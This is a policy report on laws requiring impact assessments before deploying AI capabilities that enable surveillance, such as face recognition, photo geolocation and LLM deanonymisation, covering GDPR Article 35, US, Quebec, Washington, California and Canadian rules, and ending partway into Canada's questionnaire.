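# Prior impact assessment requirements for AI capabilities that enable surveillance

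## What is a prior impact assessment, and which AI capabilities make surveillance possible?

An impact assessment is a written analysis of a project's likely effects on people, with measures to reduce harm, that an organisation should finish before the project goes ahead. Chelmer Valley High School, which has about 1,200 pupils in Essex, England, was required to write one before it began using facial recognition for canteen payments in March 2023, but did not. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reprimanded the school the following year and explained why in *Essex school reprimanded after using facial recognition technology for canteen payments* (2024).

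The school had sent parents a slip to return if they objected, and until November 2023 it treated silence as consent, although the law requires explicit permission and most of the pupils were old enough to decide for themselves. It had not asked its data protection officer, the parents or the pupils for their views. Writing the missing impact assessment would have required the school to describe and defend these arrangements, giving it a good chance of spotting the problems while the cameras were still a proposal.

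Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart require the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any high-risk use of that data. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) based its reprimand of a school on Article 35(1) (*Chelmer Valley High School*, 2024). US federal agencies and many other public bodies must carry out a privacy impact assessment (PIA), which is older and broader than the DPIA. An algorithmic impact assessment examines an automated system's effects on people, whether or not those effects come from the use of their personal data. Canada's federal version is a scored questionnaire. The EU AI Act also requires certain organisations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use high-risk AI systems.

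### From environmental statements to self-assessment

The idea of prior impact assessment came from environmental law. In 1970 the US began to require an environmental impact statement for major projects. *Privacy impact assessment* (Clarke, 2009), a history of the method, traces the privacy version to that rule and to the "technology assessments" that an office of the US Congress produced from 1972 to 1995. Clarke observed that when a statute requires only a statement, a project's backers can gloss over the damage and still win approval. Practitioners responded with the environmental impact assessment, a fuller process that adds prior publication, public consultation and review, and ends with the statement.

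Two American bodies raised the idea behind the privacy impact assessment (PIA) in the 1970s, before it had a settled name. A 1973 report for the US health department called for the people behind any new personal data system to ask how they might achieve its purposes without collecting the data. In 1977 a federal study commission complained that US privacy law offered no way to answer the question "Should a particular record-keeping policy, practice, or system exist at all?" The term "privacy impact assessment" became current in the mid-1990s, when privacy commissioners in Canada, New Zealand and Australia took up the method. The US tax agency issued guidance in December 1996, and by June 1998 Ontario's government had made a completed PIA a condition of Cabinet approval for information technology projects.

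The scope of the term has been disputed ever since. Clarke reserves it for work that is done before or alongside a system's development, considers the interests of those affected, and feeds back into the design. His definition excludes audits of running systems and checks of legal compliance. *The Emergence of Privacy Impact Assessments* (Tancock, Pearson and Charlesworth, 2010) adds that the assessment should help decision-makers decide whether a project should go ahead and in what form. The US federal record was dismal by Clarke's standard, and he thought the Department of Homeland Security's assessments were PIAs in name only. This failure is commonly called box-ticking, which means completing an assessment to satisfy a rule without letting it affect what the organisation builds or whether it builds it. Clarke also doubted that lawmakers could fix the problem by requiring more assessments,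 since a duty to write one for every project tends to encourage form-filling.

Article 20 of the 1995 EU Data Protection Directive, headed "prior checking", required member states to determine which uses of data were likely to present specific risks and to make sure that someone examined them before they began. Clarke counted about 17 countries that had put the rule into national law, with very patchy coverage. The Directive also required organisations in general to notify regulators of their data processing. The GDPR, which replaced the Directive in 2018, dropped that requirement. *Recital 89 Elimination of the general reporting requirement*, on GDPR.eu, explains that notification cost money and effort and did not always improve protection, so the law should concentrate on processing likely to create a high risk, particularly processing that uses new technologies. The controller must now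 assess high-risk processing itself, "prior to the processing", as legalguide.ie puts it in *High Risk Holders*. It has to approach the regulator only if high risk remains after safeguards, a step the GDPR calls prior consultation.

This sensibly saved effort, since nobody could read millions of notifications carefully. It also means that the party with the strongest interest in going ahead now judges the risk.

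### How face matching works

In this report, a surveillance-enabling capability is an AI function that can identify, locate or follow people, whatever its intended purpose. Face recognition is the best-documented example. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the scientific bodies that advise the US government, divides the software into three parts. A detector finds a face in an image, then crops and straightens it. A feature extractor, now usually a neural network, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator then computes a single similarity score from two templates.

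Developers train the neural network on labelled photographs of many thousands or millions of people, taken in different light, from different angles and at different ages, until it produces similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. A template contains no name, but it is still sensitive because an attacker can, with some difficulty, turn it back into an image resembling the original face.

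Operators use the scores in two ways. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, such as a phone checking whether a face matches its owner's. Identification is a one-to-many search, in which the software compares a face with every template in a stored collection and returns the closest matches, along with any information the operator has filed with them, such as names. Anyone who has a good verification model and a large set of labelled faces has most of what a search engine for people requires, so an assessment of verification alone offers little reassurance about identification.

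Each developer uses its own scoring scale (one runs to 19,000). The scores are not probabilities, and no standard fixes what counts as a strong match. The system's owner therefore sets a threshold, often on the supplier's advice, and the software reports only scores above it. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, in which the software pairs two different people, but it also misses more true ones. Accuracy also depends heavily on image quality. The best algorithms of 2023 returned the right person in 99.9 percent of searches against a database of 12 million police mugshots, but the National Academies warn that accuracy falls sharply when the subject does not cooperate with the photographer.

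Police use facial recognition in two ways. Live facial recognition immediately compares passing faces with a watchlist, a set of images of people the operator wants to find, and raises an alert on a possible match. Retrospective facial recognition searches stored images later. In criminal investigations, the operator usually sets no similarity threshold, so even when the person is not in the database, the software returns its closest candidates and a human reviewer has to reject them all.

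The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested live facial recognition software on video of 401 volunteers who had walked past police cameras in London in 2022 (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, 2026). At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used on the street, the software recognised 89 percent of the people on the watchlist. People who were not on the watchlist set off a false alert about once in 5,700 passes when it held 18,000 images, and about once in 57,000 when it held 1,800. The longer list produces more false alerts because each image adds another chance of an accidental resemblance.

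Those rates are based on little data. Only three volunteers set off a false alert at that threshold, even against 180,000 images, and the laboratory scaled its figures down from that result. More troubling, at a threshold of 50 with 18,000 images, false alerts differed between demographic groups by more than chance would explain. The rate for the worst-affected group exceeded 1 in 1,000, the limit suggested in guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Lowering the threshold by five points, which an operator can do after buying the software, was enough that it was no longer equitable on the laboratory's own criteria.

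Field results can differ from laboratory results. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that Cambridge University researchers tested Corsight's software at the same threshold of 55 and found that it correctly identified just over half of the people on the watchlist. An assessment that gives only the laboratory's 89 percent would not show how well the software performs in the field.

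### Following, locating and naming people without a face

Cameras can track someone without identifying them by name. In person re-identification, software converts a person's clothing and build into a list of numbers, much as it does with a face, and looks for near matches in footage from other cameras. Number-plate readers, which are simpler, photograph a plate, convert the characters to text, and log the time and place. The log can be checked against a list of wanted vehicles to produce alerts, and if it is kept for months it becomes a record of vehicles' journeys.

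These products are designed and sold for watching people or vehicles. The ability to work out where a photograph was taken, by contrast, has appeared in general-purpose models. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao et al., 2026) tested this on 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything else that gave the location away directly. Its method asks a commercial model to list visible clues, such as vegetation, building style and settlement pattern, and then to narrow its guess from region to locality. Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed 26 percent of the photographs within one kilometre and 58 percent within 25 kilometres, at a cost of about 17 cents each. Broad features of the scene were mostly enough to identify the region, but precise locations depended on small, distinctive details that people posting photographs would not think to crop out.

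Purpose-built tools once seemed to be better than general AI models at working out where a photograph was taken. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, found that much of this lead came from a flaw in the tests: most of the test photographs came from people whose other pictures were already in the tools' reference data. When the researchers removed the overlap, the leading specialised tool's accuracy at naming the country in a set of street-level images dropped from 74 percent to 47 percent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, which uses no reference data, stayed at 66 percent. On a set of Flickr photographs, Gemini placed 24 percent within a kilometre, twice the share of the best specialised tool. The strongest photo locator in these tests was a general assistant that millions of people use for other things.

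AI has also made it cheaper to identify people who use pseudonyms, which a skilled investigator could already do from clues in what they write or say. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each person had written. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess the rest, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. The researchers acknowledge that these people were much easier to identify than most, because people who publish their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to harder cases, though. The agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists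 from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before release.

A law can require the buyer of a face recognition system to assess its impact, or require an assessment before the system is installed. When a stalker uploads a photograph to a chatbot, there is no such buyer or installation to attach the duty to, and the model's developer never set out to run a surveillance project.

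### Who could assess, and at what stage

The four parties involved are the developer, who builds a model; the vendor, who packages it into a product; the deployer, who uses the product on people; and the people watched, who seldom have a say. One company may be both developer and vendor. In the Essex case, the secondary school was both the deployer and the controller, so it had the duty to assess the technology. Its outside supplier was a processor, a firm that handles data on the controller's behalf.

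A good assessment needs information from both the developer and the deployer. Developers choose the training images and know how the model performs in their own tests, but the National Academies point out that they rarely train on data from the places where customers will use the model. Deployers know the location, the watchlist and the threshold, but usually know little about how the model was built.

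An assessment could take place at any of five stages. An earlier one can change more but has less evidence to draw on. The first stage is research. In 2014 Facebook researchers trained a neural network on photographs of 4,030 people and greatly improved the accuracy of facial recognition. An assessor at the time would have had to guess whether the approach would work on populations of millions and whether others would adopt it, as most of the industry did over the next decade.

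The next step, training, raises a question about a different group of people, those whose faces the model learns from. Researchers used to collect such pictures from the web, and several of the resulting databases were released but are no longer available because of privacy and ethical objections.

The third stage is feature design, when a company turns a general ability into something its customers can do. A vendor decides whether its product will search a whole database or only verify one person, and the company behind a chatbot decides whether it will answer when a user asks where a stranger's photograph was taken. These choices are still easy to reverse, and an assessor can already describe the harm they could cause.

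The deployer's first opportunity for an assessment is at purchase, when it can still refuse, choose another supplier or write limits into the contract. An assessment counts as prior only until first use, and by then only questions such as thresholds, watchlists, signs and consent remain open. Even a careful assessment can become outdated, because the system it describes may no longer be the one in use. One vendor's error rates have roughly halved each year since 2017, and an operator who installs the newer algorithm and reruns old images may find matches that the earlier software missed.

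Whether a duty to assess could govern these capabilities depends on whether the law can apply as early as the stages when they are developed, and whether writing the assessment changes what anyone builds, buys or switches on.

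## What does data protection law require before processing begins?

Article 35 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) if a project's processing of personal data is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Processing covers almost anything an organisation can do with information about an identifiable person, including collecting it, comparing it with other records and deleting it.

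Lawyers still rely on the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017, usually cited as WP248) to interpret the duty in practice. The Working Party was a panel of national regulators that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced in 2018. The Working Party took "rights and freedoms" to mean mainly privacy and data protection, but also free speech, freedom of movement and protection from discrimination. Facial recognition cameras can affect all of these.

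### Which processing needs a DPIA

Article 35(3) lists three kinds of processing that always call for one:

- a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects;
- large-scale processing of criminal records or of "special categories" of data, which include health data and biometric data that serves to identify someone;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

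The Working Party counts any place open to any member of the public as publicly accessible, such as streets, shopping centres and public libraries. Live facial recognition on a busy street therefore falls under both the special-category and the monitoring headings.

Smaller projects are harder to classify because the GDPR does not define "large scale". The Working Party tells controllers to consider the number of people, the amount of data, how long the processing lasts and how wide an area it covers. A school canteen that scans the faces of 1,200 pupils is closed to the public, and its processing may not count as large scale. For projects like this, the controller has to judge the risk itself, and the Working Party drew up nine criteria to help. The table applies them to a hypothetical shop that compares every customer's face with a watchlist of suspected thieves.

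| Criterion in WP248 | Does the shop meet it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring of people | Doubtful: the software scores resemblance, not behaviour |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Only if a match locks the door without a guard's decision |
| Systematic monitoring | Yes |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes: biometric data that identifies people |
| Large scale | Probably, with thousands of visitors a day |
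| Matching or combining datasets beyond what people would expect | Yes, if other shops supply part of the watchlist |
| Vulnerable people | Yes: children come in |
| Innovative technology | Probably, though face recognition is commoner than it was in 2017 |
| Processing that stops people using a service or exercising a right | Yes, if the shop turns matched people away |

As a rule of thumb, processing that meets two criteria needs a DPIA, though the Working Party adds that one can be enough. The shop easily meets two, as would Chelmer Valley High School, which used sensitive data about children with a fairly new technology. Planned safeguards do not exempt a controller, because the criteria apply regardless of them. A controller that still thinks the risk is low when its processing meets the criteria should write down its reasons. When it is unclear whether a DPIA is required, the Working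 Party recommends doing one.

Two of the Working Party's examples resemble the capabilities of newer AI systems. A camera system that picks out cars on a motorway and reads their number plates needs a DPIA, and so does gathering social media posts to build profiles of people. The second example meets four of the criteria even though the posts are public. A company that used an AI agent to identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts would probably need a DPIA too.

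National regulators must also publish lists of processing that needs a DPIA, and may publish lists of processing that does not. In September 2018, the EDPB issued 22 opinions on the draft lists, asking some regulators to add entries and others to remove them (Rijo, 2026, *DPIA*).

One DPIA may cover a set of similar operations. The Working Party's example is a railway operator assessing video surveillance at all its stations in one document. This is reasonable for ordinary cameras but suits facial recognition less well, because error rates measured at one station may not hold at the others.

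### What the assessment must contain and who has a say

Under Article 35(7), the controller's impact assessment must at least describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, assess the risks to people, and set out the measures that will reduce them. The controller can choose its own method and format.

The necessity assessment is the part of a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) most likely to show that a project is unjustified before processing begins. The controller has to consider whether something less intrusive would achieve the same purpose, and then whether the benefit justifies the remaining intrusion. The controller also has to assess the risks to the people whose data it uses, whereas information security teams usually assess the risks to their own organisation. For example, a DPIA has to cover how the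 theft of a customer database would harm the customers.

If the controller has a data protection officer, it must ask for that person's advice. Public authorities and organisations whose main business involves large-scale monitoring must appoint one. The controller does not have to follow the advice, but the Working Party wants both the advice and the controller's decision to appear in the DPIA, where a regulator can later compare them. Any processor, such as the firm that supplies the shop's software, must help with the assessment and provide information.

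The duty to consult the people affected is weaker. Article 35(9) tells the controller to seek their views or those of their representatives "where appropriate", and allows the consultation to be limited to protect commercial interests, public interests or security. The Working Party suggests surveys or questions to staff representatives, and points out that asking people for consent is no substitute for asking their opinion. A controller should record its reasons if it goes against the views it hears or decides not to seek any. Protecting confidential business plans is an acceptable reason for not seeking them. These rules give the controller of a surveillance project a lot of discretion. A shop can survey its regular customers fairly cheaply, but it is unlikely to ask the people on its watchlist, who have the most to lose.

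The controller must review the processing against the DPIA at least when the risk changes. The Working Party gives a new technology and a new purpose for the data as examples of such changes. Facial recognition systems can also change in many smaller ways, such as a longer watchlist, a software update or a lower match threshold.

### How early is "prior to the processing"?

Article 35 requires the controller to finish the assessment "prior to the processing", which means before it first does anything with personal data for that purpose. For the shop, this deadline falls before it scans any customer, because uploading photographs of suspected thieves to the watchlist is already processing. But the deadline can fall well after the shop has chosen a supplier, signed the contract and mounted the cameras, since none of those steps necessarily involves personal data.

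The Working Party advises controllers to start the DPIA as early in the design as is practicable, even if they do not yet know all the details. They should update it as the design develops, and the prospect of later changes is not a valid reason to delay. This is good advice, and it fits the separate duty in Article 25 to build data protection into the design of processing. However, Article 35 itself requires only that the DPIA be done before processing starts. A shop that begins its DPIA the week before opening may meet that deadline, but it will already have spent the money and will have a strong incentive to conclude that the risks are acceptable.

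The assessment is due earlier when development itself uses personal data. Training a face recognition model on photographs of real people is processing, so a developer that is a controller under the GDPR must assess a high-risk training project before collecting the photographs. A developer that writes the same software but tests it only on artificial faces has no such duty at that stage.

Even when the duty applies during development, it covers only some of the people affected. Article 35 concerns the "envisaged processing operations", and for a developer that only trains and sells a model these are collecting the photographs and training on them. The developer has to consider the people in the training set but, on the wording of the article, not the passers-by whom its customers will later scan, because that scanning will be the customers' processing. The Working Party says that a maker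 of hardware or software can usefully write a DPIA for its product, such as a smart meter, but treats this as optional. The organisation that deploys the product must still write its own.

### When the regulator must hear about it

Most DPIAs never reach a regulator. Under the wording of Article 36, a controller must consult the regulator before processing if the project would be high-risk without the controller's safeguards. This would cover nearly every DPIA, because a DPIA is required only when a project is likely to be high-risk. The Working Party, relying on the GDPR's explanatory recitals, reads the article more narrowly and counts only the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

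The narrower reading keeps the number of consultations manageable. It also lets a shop that rates its own remaining risk "medium" go ahead without telling anyone.

A controller that consults the regulator sends the full DPIA and describes the purposes, the safeguards and each party's responsibilities. The regulator has up to eight weeks to reply and can extend this by six weeks for a complex case. It can pause these periods while it waits for information it has requested. If it thinks the processing would break the law, it must give written advice, and it may use its powers under Article 58, which include warnings, orders to change the processing, and temporary or permanent bans. Otherwise it does not have to give written advice, and its silence does not rule out later enforcement.

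Consultation is therefore weaker than a licence, but Article 36(5) lets EU member states require prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest. The UK removed this paragraph from its version of the GDPR when it left the EU's legal system, as the amendment notes to *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation* show. The rest of the UK text is nearly identical, with the Information Commissioner as the regulator.

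A controller that skips a required DPIA, does it incorrectly or fails to consult can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR doubles these limits for breaches of its core rules, including those on biometric data. Having a written assessment does not by itself protect a controller. FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks low and was still fined under Article 35, according to Rijo.

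### The parallel rules for police

The Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680), rather than the GDPR, applies when police forces use personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Each member state has to write the directive into national law, as the UK did in Part 3 of its Data Protection Act 2018. The Article 29 Working Party notes that Article 27 of the directive also requires an impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk.

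The impact assessment required of police is less demanding. Article 27 of the directive requires a general description of the processing, an assessment of the risks and the measures to address them. It does not list types of processing that automatically require an assessment, and it does not require police to seek the views of those affected or to assess necessity and proportionality. Police must still meet a necessity test, because Article 10 allows them to use biometric data for identification only where "strictly necessary". But they do not have to show in the impact assessment that they have met it, unless national law or guidance requires this.

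Prior consultation under the directive applies to processing that will form part of a new filing system. The regulator has six weeks to respond, extendable by a month. The directive sets no maximum fine and leaves penalties to the member states. If the shop passes its matches to the police, the GDPR covers the shop's part and the directive covers the police's, so each may have to do its own assessment of what a customer would experience as one system.

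### A common template

The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), adopted as version 1.0 on 10 March 2026, is the first EU-wide DPIA form for controllers. It came almost eight years after the GDPR took effect, and its use is voluntary. In *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), the EDPB opened the template to public comment until 9 June, after which national regulators are to adopt it as their only standard or bring their own templates into line with it. The EDPB (2026) planned to finalise the text after the consultation but does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

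The template has separate sections for two kinds of risk that many assessments combine, which are harm that occurs when the processing works as planned and harm from accidents, attacks and misuse. The distinction matters for surveillance because a perfectly secure system that recognises everyone correctly can still do harm. The controller must also provide evidence that the processing is effective and is the least intrusive option, for example by comparing alternatives. Finally, the controller decides whether to reject the project, consult the regulator, approve the project, or approve it on stated conditions.

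According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the data and technology lawyer Peter Craddock argues that the template's tick-boxes suggest that meeting any one of the nine criteria triggers the duty, whereas the 2017 guidelines require two. A reader could take the form that way, but the guidelines say that one criterion can be enough. His complaint that the template lists the GDPR's principles without explaining what they mean in practice is stronger.

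### Working through the shop's figures

Suppose 10,000 people visit the shop each day and 5 of them are on its watchlist. The supplier offers two thresholds. The lower one detects 80 percent of listed people and wrongly matches 0.1 percent of everyone else. The higher one detects 60 percent and wrongly matches 0.01 percent.

| Per day | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Listed people detected | 4 | 3 |
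| Listed people missed | 1 | 2 |
| Other customers wrongly matched | about 10 | about 1 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 29 percent | 75 percent |

The false match rates are tiny, but they apply to 9,995 people, while the detection rates apply to 5. At the lower threshold, a guard who responds to an alert will approach an innocent customer about seven times in ten. Compared with the higher threshold, the lower one detects one more listed person a day and flags nine more innocent customers.

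A less scrupulous assessment could use the same figures to report, accurately, that the lower setting "detects 80 percent of known offenders" and "clears 99.9 percent of other customers". Article 35 does not say which statistics the controller must give, so the assessment helps people decide only if its writer multiplies these rates by the number of people they apply to.

An honest writer would also consider who receives the false alerts. In practice they will not fall at random, because a person who looks like someone on the list may set off the alarm on every visit. If they were random, someone who shopped once a week would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one false alert in a year at the lower threshold, and about 0.5 percent at the higher. False alerts may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose that 1,000 of the daily visitors belong to a group with a false match rate of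 0.55 percent, and that the rate for everyone else is 0.05 percent. The total is still about ten a day, but that group, a tenth of the customers, receives more than half of the false alerts.

Besides changing the threshold, the shop can shorten its watchlist. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, cutting the watchlist to a tenth of its length cut the false alert rate to a tenth. If the same held here, and all five listed visitors were still on the shorter list, the shop could keep the lower threshold and get about four true alerts and one false one, which is better than either of the supplier's options. The shop would have to remove most of the people on its list, perhaps keeping only those with a record of violence or repeated theft, and explain how it chose whom to keep.

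All these figures rest on estimates. The supplier's detection rate may come from laboratory tests, and the five listed visitors a day may be only the manager's impression. If only one listed person came in each day, even the higher threshold would produce more false alerts than true ones. The shop could run a trial to check the estimates, but a trial would scan real customers, so it would need its own DPIA first. That DPIA would have to use the supplier's figures and commit the shop to reviewing them once it had its own.

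Whatever the threshold, the shop scans nearly 10,000 people who are not on the list to find three or four who are. A correct alert does not always prevent a theft, because a listed person may have come in to buy something. If one in three of those detected at the higher threshold intended to steal, the shop would prevent about one theft a day. The assessment would have to compare this with what a second guard, security tags or locked cabinets could achieve without collecting biometric data. If they would do nearly as well, the processing is unnecessary and should be rejected on the EDPB's form.

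If the alternatives clearly fell short and the shop had a legal ground for using biometric data, the assessment could support approving the plan with conditions. These might be the higher threshold or the short list, a check by trained staff before anyone approaches a customer, and a review after a month. If the shop could not make a wrongful public accusation unlikely enough, it would have to consult the regulator or give up the plan. The EDPB notes that a severe enough harm can be unacceptable even when it is unlikely.

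### Proposed changes to Article 35

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the DPIA rules as part of the Digital Omnibus (2025/0360), a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, a briefing by the Irish law firm Matheson, the EDPB would draw up one EU-wide list of processing that needs a DPIA and one of processing that does not, along with a common template and method. The Commission would review these, change them if necessary and adopt them as binding rules, so the template, which is now voluntary, could become compulsory.

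EU governments broadly accepted this part of the plan. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) summarised a compromise text that kept the common template and the single list that would replace 27 national ones. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that talks could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. National leaders had asked in March for a deal by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Until the package becomes law, the existing Article 35 applies.

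A single list could end arguments over whether a particular kind of camera or search tool needs an assessment. Each entry would also matter more, because a capability on the exempt list would need no assessment in any member state. None of the changes Matheson describes would move the deadline earlier than the start of processing.

Other parts of the June compromise would affect surveillance tools more directly. It would add two exceptions to the ban on processing sensitive data, one for biometric verification and one for developing AI systems. Both would make it easier to conclude in a DPIA that a project is lawful. But the text would also extend the duty of data protection by design to processors, which would include many suppliers of facial recognition. According to the note, many governments had found the package hard to examine because it came without its own impact assessment.

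## Which laws require an assessment before a system is built or bought?

Under the GDPR, the hypothetical shop could buy its cameras before its assessment is due. A few laws elsewhere set an earlier deadline, and others explicitly list identification technology as a trigger for an assessment. Most of the earlier deadlines apply to governments but not private companies.

### Before developing or buying

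The oldest of these laws is section 208 of the US E-Government Act of 2002. According to Route Fifty's *Are e-gov act's privacy reviews a hollow demand?* (2003), a federal agency must complete a privacy impact assessment "before developing or procuring" information technology that collects, maintains or disseminates identifiable information. An agency also needs one for any new electronic collection of information that would let someone contact a specific person. The U.S. Department of Justice's *E-Government Act of 2002* adds that substantial changes to existing technology require one too. An agency that wanted the shop's cameras would therefore have to write its assessment before it signed the contract, while it could still easily drop the purchase.

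Section 208's wording also covers a case that the GDPR misses. A US agency that built face recognition software and tested it only on artificial faces would still have to conduct a privacy impact assessment, because the requirement depends on what the finished system will do with identifiable information.

The agency's chief information officer, or an official of similar rank, reviews the assessment, and the agency publishes it where practicable. When the agency requests funding for the system, it must also send a copy to the White House budget office. The budget office could object then, but section 208 does not require its approval. The Act exempts national security systems, which include some of the most powerful surveillance tools.

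Quebec sets a similarly early deadline for private companies. Légis Québec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993), in a section added in 2021, requires a PIA for "any project to acquire, develop or overhaul an information system" that involves personal information. The business must consult its privacy lead "from the outset of the project". That person may suggest safeguards at any stage, such as training staff or naming someone to be responsible for the safeguards.

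The Quebec duty has no risk threshold, so a bakery that buys software to manage customers' orders must do an assessment, as must a company building a face search engine. The Act requires only an effort proportionate to the sensitivity, quantity and purpose of the data, so a page or two is presumably enough for the bakery, but Clarke expected this kind of universal duty to encourage form-filling. The privacy lead is by default the most senior person in the business, so the owner of a small firm may be both the person doing the assessment and the person consulted on it. The Act does not require the business to publish its PIA or send it to the regulator.

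Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, can nonetheless stop a biometric project, and has done so. *Québec's Commission de l'accès à l'information adopts a broad and liberal interpretation* (2025), a note by the law firm Torys, describes the retailer Metro's plan to use facial recognition to spot people who had been involved in shoplifting or fraud in its stores. The plan was very similar to that of the hypothetical shop. The Commission rejected it because a different statute, on information technology, required express consent from the people concerned. A shop could hardly get that consent from known thieves, let alone from every customer whose face it must scan to find them.

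The power to stop Metro came from a substantive rule on biometrics, not from the duty to assess. Quebec supports that rule by requiring organisations to declare a biometric database to the Commission at least 60 days before deployment, according to Biometric Update. A business could write a thorough PIA, conclude in good faith that its safeguards were adequate, and still be stopped for failing to meet the consent requirement.

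### Washington State's accountability report

Washington wrote its law specifically for facial recognition. Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*, which took effect in July 2021, applies to state and local government agencies, including police forces. An agency must produce an accountability report "prior to developing, procuring, or using" a facial recognition service. The procedure runs as follows:

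1. The agency files a notice of intent that states the purpose of the technology. A local agency files with its elected council or equivalent body, and a state agency with the Technology Services Board, which must post these notices online, as WaTech's *Facial Recognition* explains.
2. The agency drafts the report, opens it to public comment and holds at least three community meetings. It must consider the issues people raise before it finalises the report.
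3. The agency publishes the final report and submits it to the same body, at least 90 days before it puts the service into operation.
4. It updates the report every two years, and goes back to the public before using the service for any purpose that the report did not disclose.

This process is far more public than anything in Article 35. The agency must hold the meetings before it finalizes the report and finish the report before it buys, so residents should have a say while the agency can still choose not to buy. The 90-day rule protects them less, because the 90 days are counted from operational use, and an agency may have signed its contract long before then.

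The required contents are also unusually specific. The agency must name the vendor and version, and describe the system's capabilities, including foreseeable ones that go beyond the proposed use. A police force that planned only to search stored images would therefore have to disclose any ability the product had to scan live crowds. Vendors must disclose complaints of bias and enable independent testers to check the software. If those tests find material unfair differences between groups, the vendor has 90 days to produce and carry out a plan to reduce them.

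The statute's 1 percent threshold is too high. The agency must report its rate of false matches, but it must explain how it will address independently measured error rates only if they exceed 1 percent. A camera that wrongly matched 1 percent of 10,000 passers-by each day would raise 100 false alerts a day without exceeding that threshold. The shop's lower threshold allowed a rate of only 0.1 percent, and most of its alerts were still wrong.

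The statute does not give the council a vote on the report. The council can refuse funding, as it can for anything else, but it has no special veto like those in some city surveillance ordinances. Judges have more direct power because, except in an emergency, an agency that wants to identify people in real time or track someone persistently needs either a warrant or a court order that allows this only to find a missing person or identify a dead one.

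An agency that already had a service under contract on 1 July 2021 does not have to produce a report until it renews or extends the contract. The chapter also exempts the state's driver-licensing department, which matches the faces of licence holders, and systems that agencies run with a federal agency to check travellers at airports and seaports.

### California and the training set

California's rules have a later deadline but cover earlier stages of development. The state's privacy regulator, the CPPA, requires a business to assess the risk of certain activities "before initiating that processing" (CPPA, 2026), as the GDPR does. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, after the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them in the CPPA's September 2025 filing. They apply to businesses above certain size thresholds, not to government agencies.

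California's rules differ from the GDPR in listing specific activities that require an assessment. A business must carry one out if it processes personal information that it intends to use to train facial recognition, emotion recognition or any other technology that verifies identity or physically identifies or profiles people. The regulator gives the example of a hypothetical technology provider, Business D, that plans to extract faceprints from consumers' photographs to train its own facial recognition. Facebook's researchers did something similar in 2014. Under the GDPR, a company planning such training must first work out whether it is likely to be high-risk, while California's rules require an assessment without that step.

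The phrase "intends to use" is also broad, covering a business that uses the information for such training, plans to, permits others to, or advertises that use. A company that collects photographs and lets another firm train a face matcher on them has to do an assessment, even if it never trains anything itself.

The list also requires a business to assess automated processing that infers the location or movements of its own workers, students or applicants from systematic observation. The same goes for processing that infers details such as someone's behaviour or health from their presence in a sensitive location. Selling personal information and processing sensitive information also require an assessment, so the shop's cameras would probably need one on more than one ground.

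The assessment must weigh the risks to consumers' privacy against the benefits to the business, the consumer, other parties and the public. It must give a specific purpose rather than a generic one such as security, a requirement that would have improved many European DPIAs. The report must record whether the business will go ahead, and someone with a say in that decision must review and approve it. The rules state that the goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits, whereas Article 35 does not state this goal. However, the business does the weighing and counts its own profits as a benefit.

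Each year, a business that conducted risk assessments must send the CPPA a summary rather than the full reports. The summary gives the number of assessments conducted or updated and the kinds of activity and data involved, and an executive must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true. The agency or the state's attorney general can demand the full reports, which the business must then provide within 30 days. The rules do not require businesses to publish their assessments. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that were already running, and the first submissions, covering assessments conducted in 2026 and 2027, are due by 1 April 2028. A business must review each assessment every three years and update it within 45 days of a change that materially raises the risk.

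### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since April 2019, requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment that produces a numerical score. The current form, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Each answer earns points according to how much risk it adds or removes.

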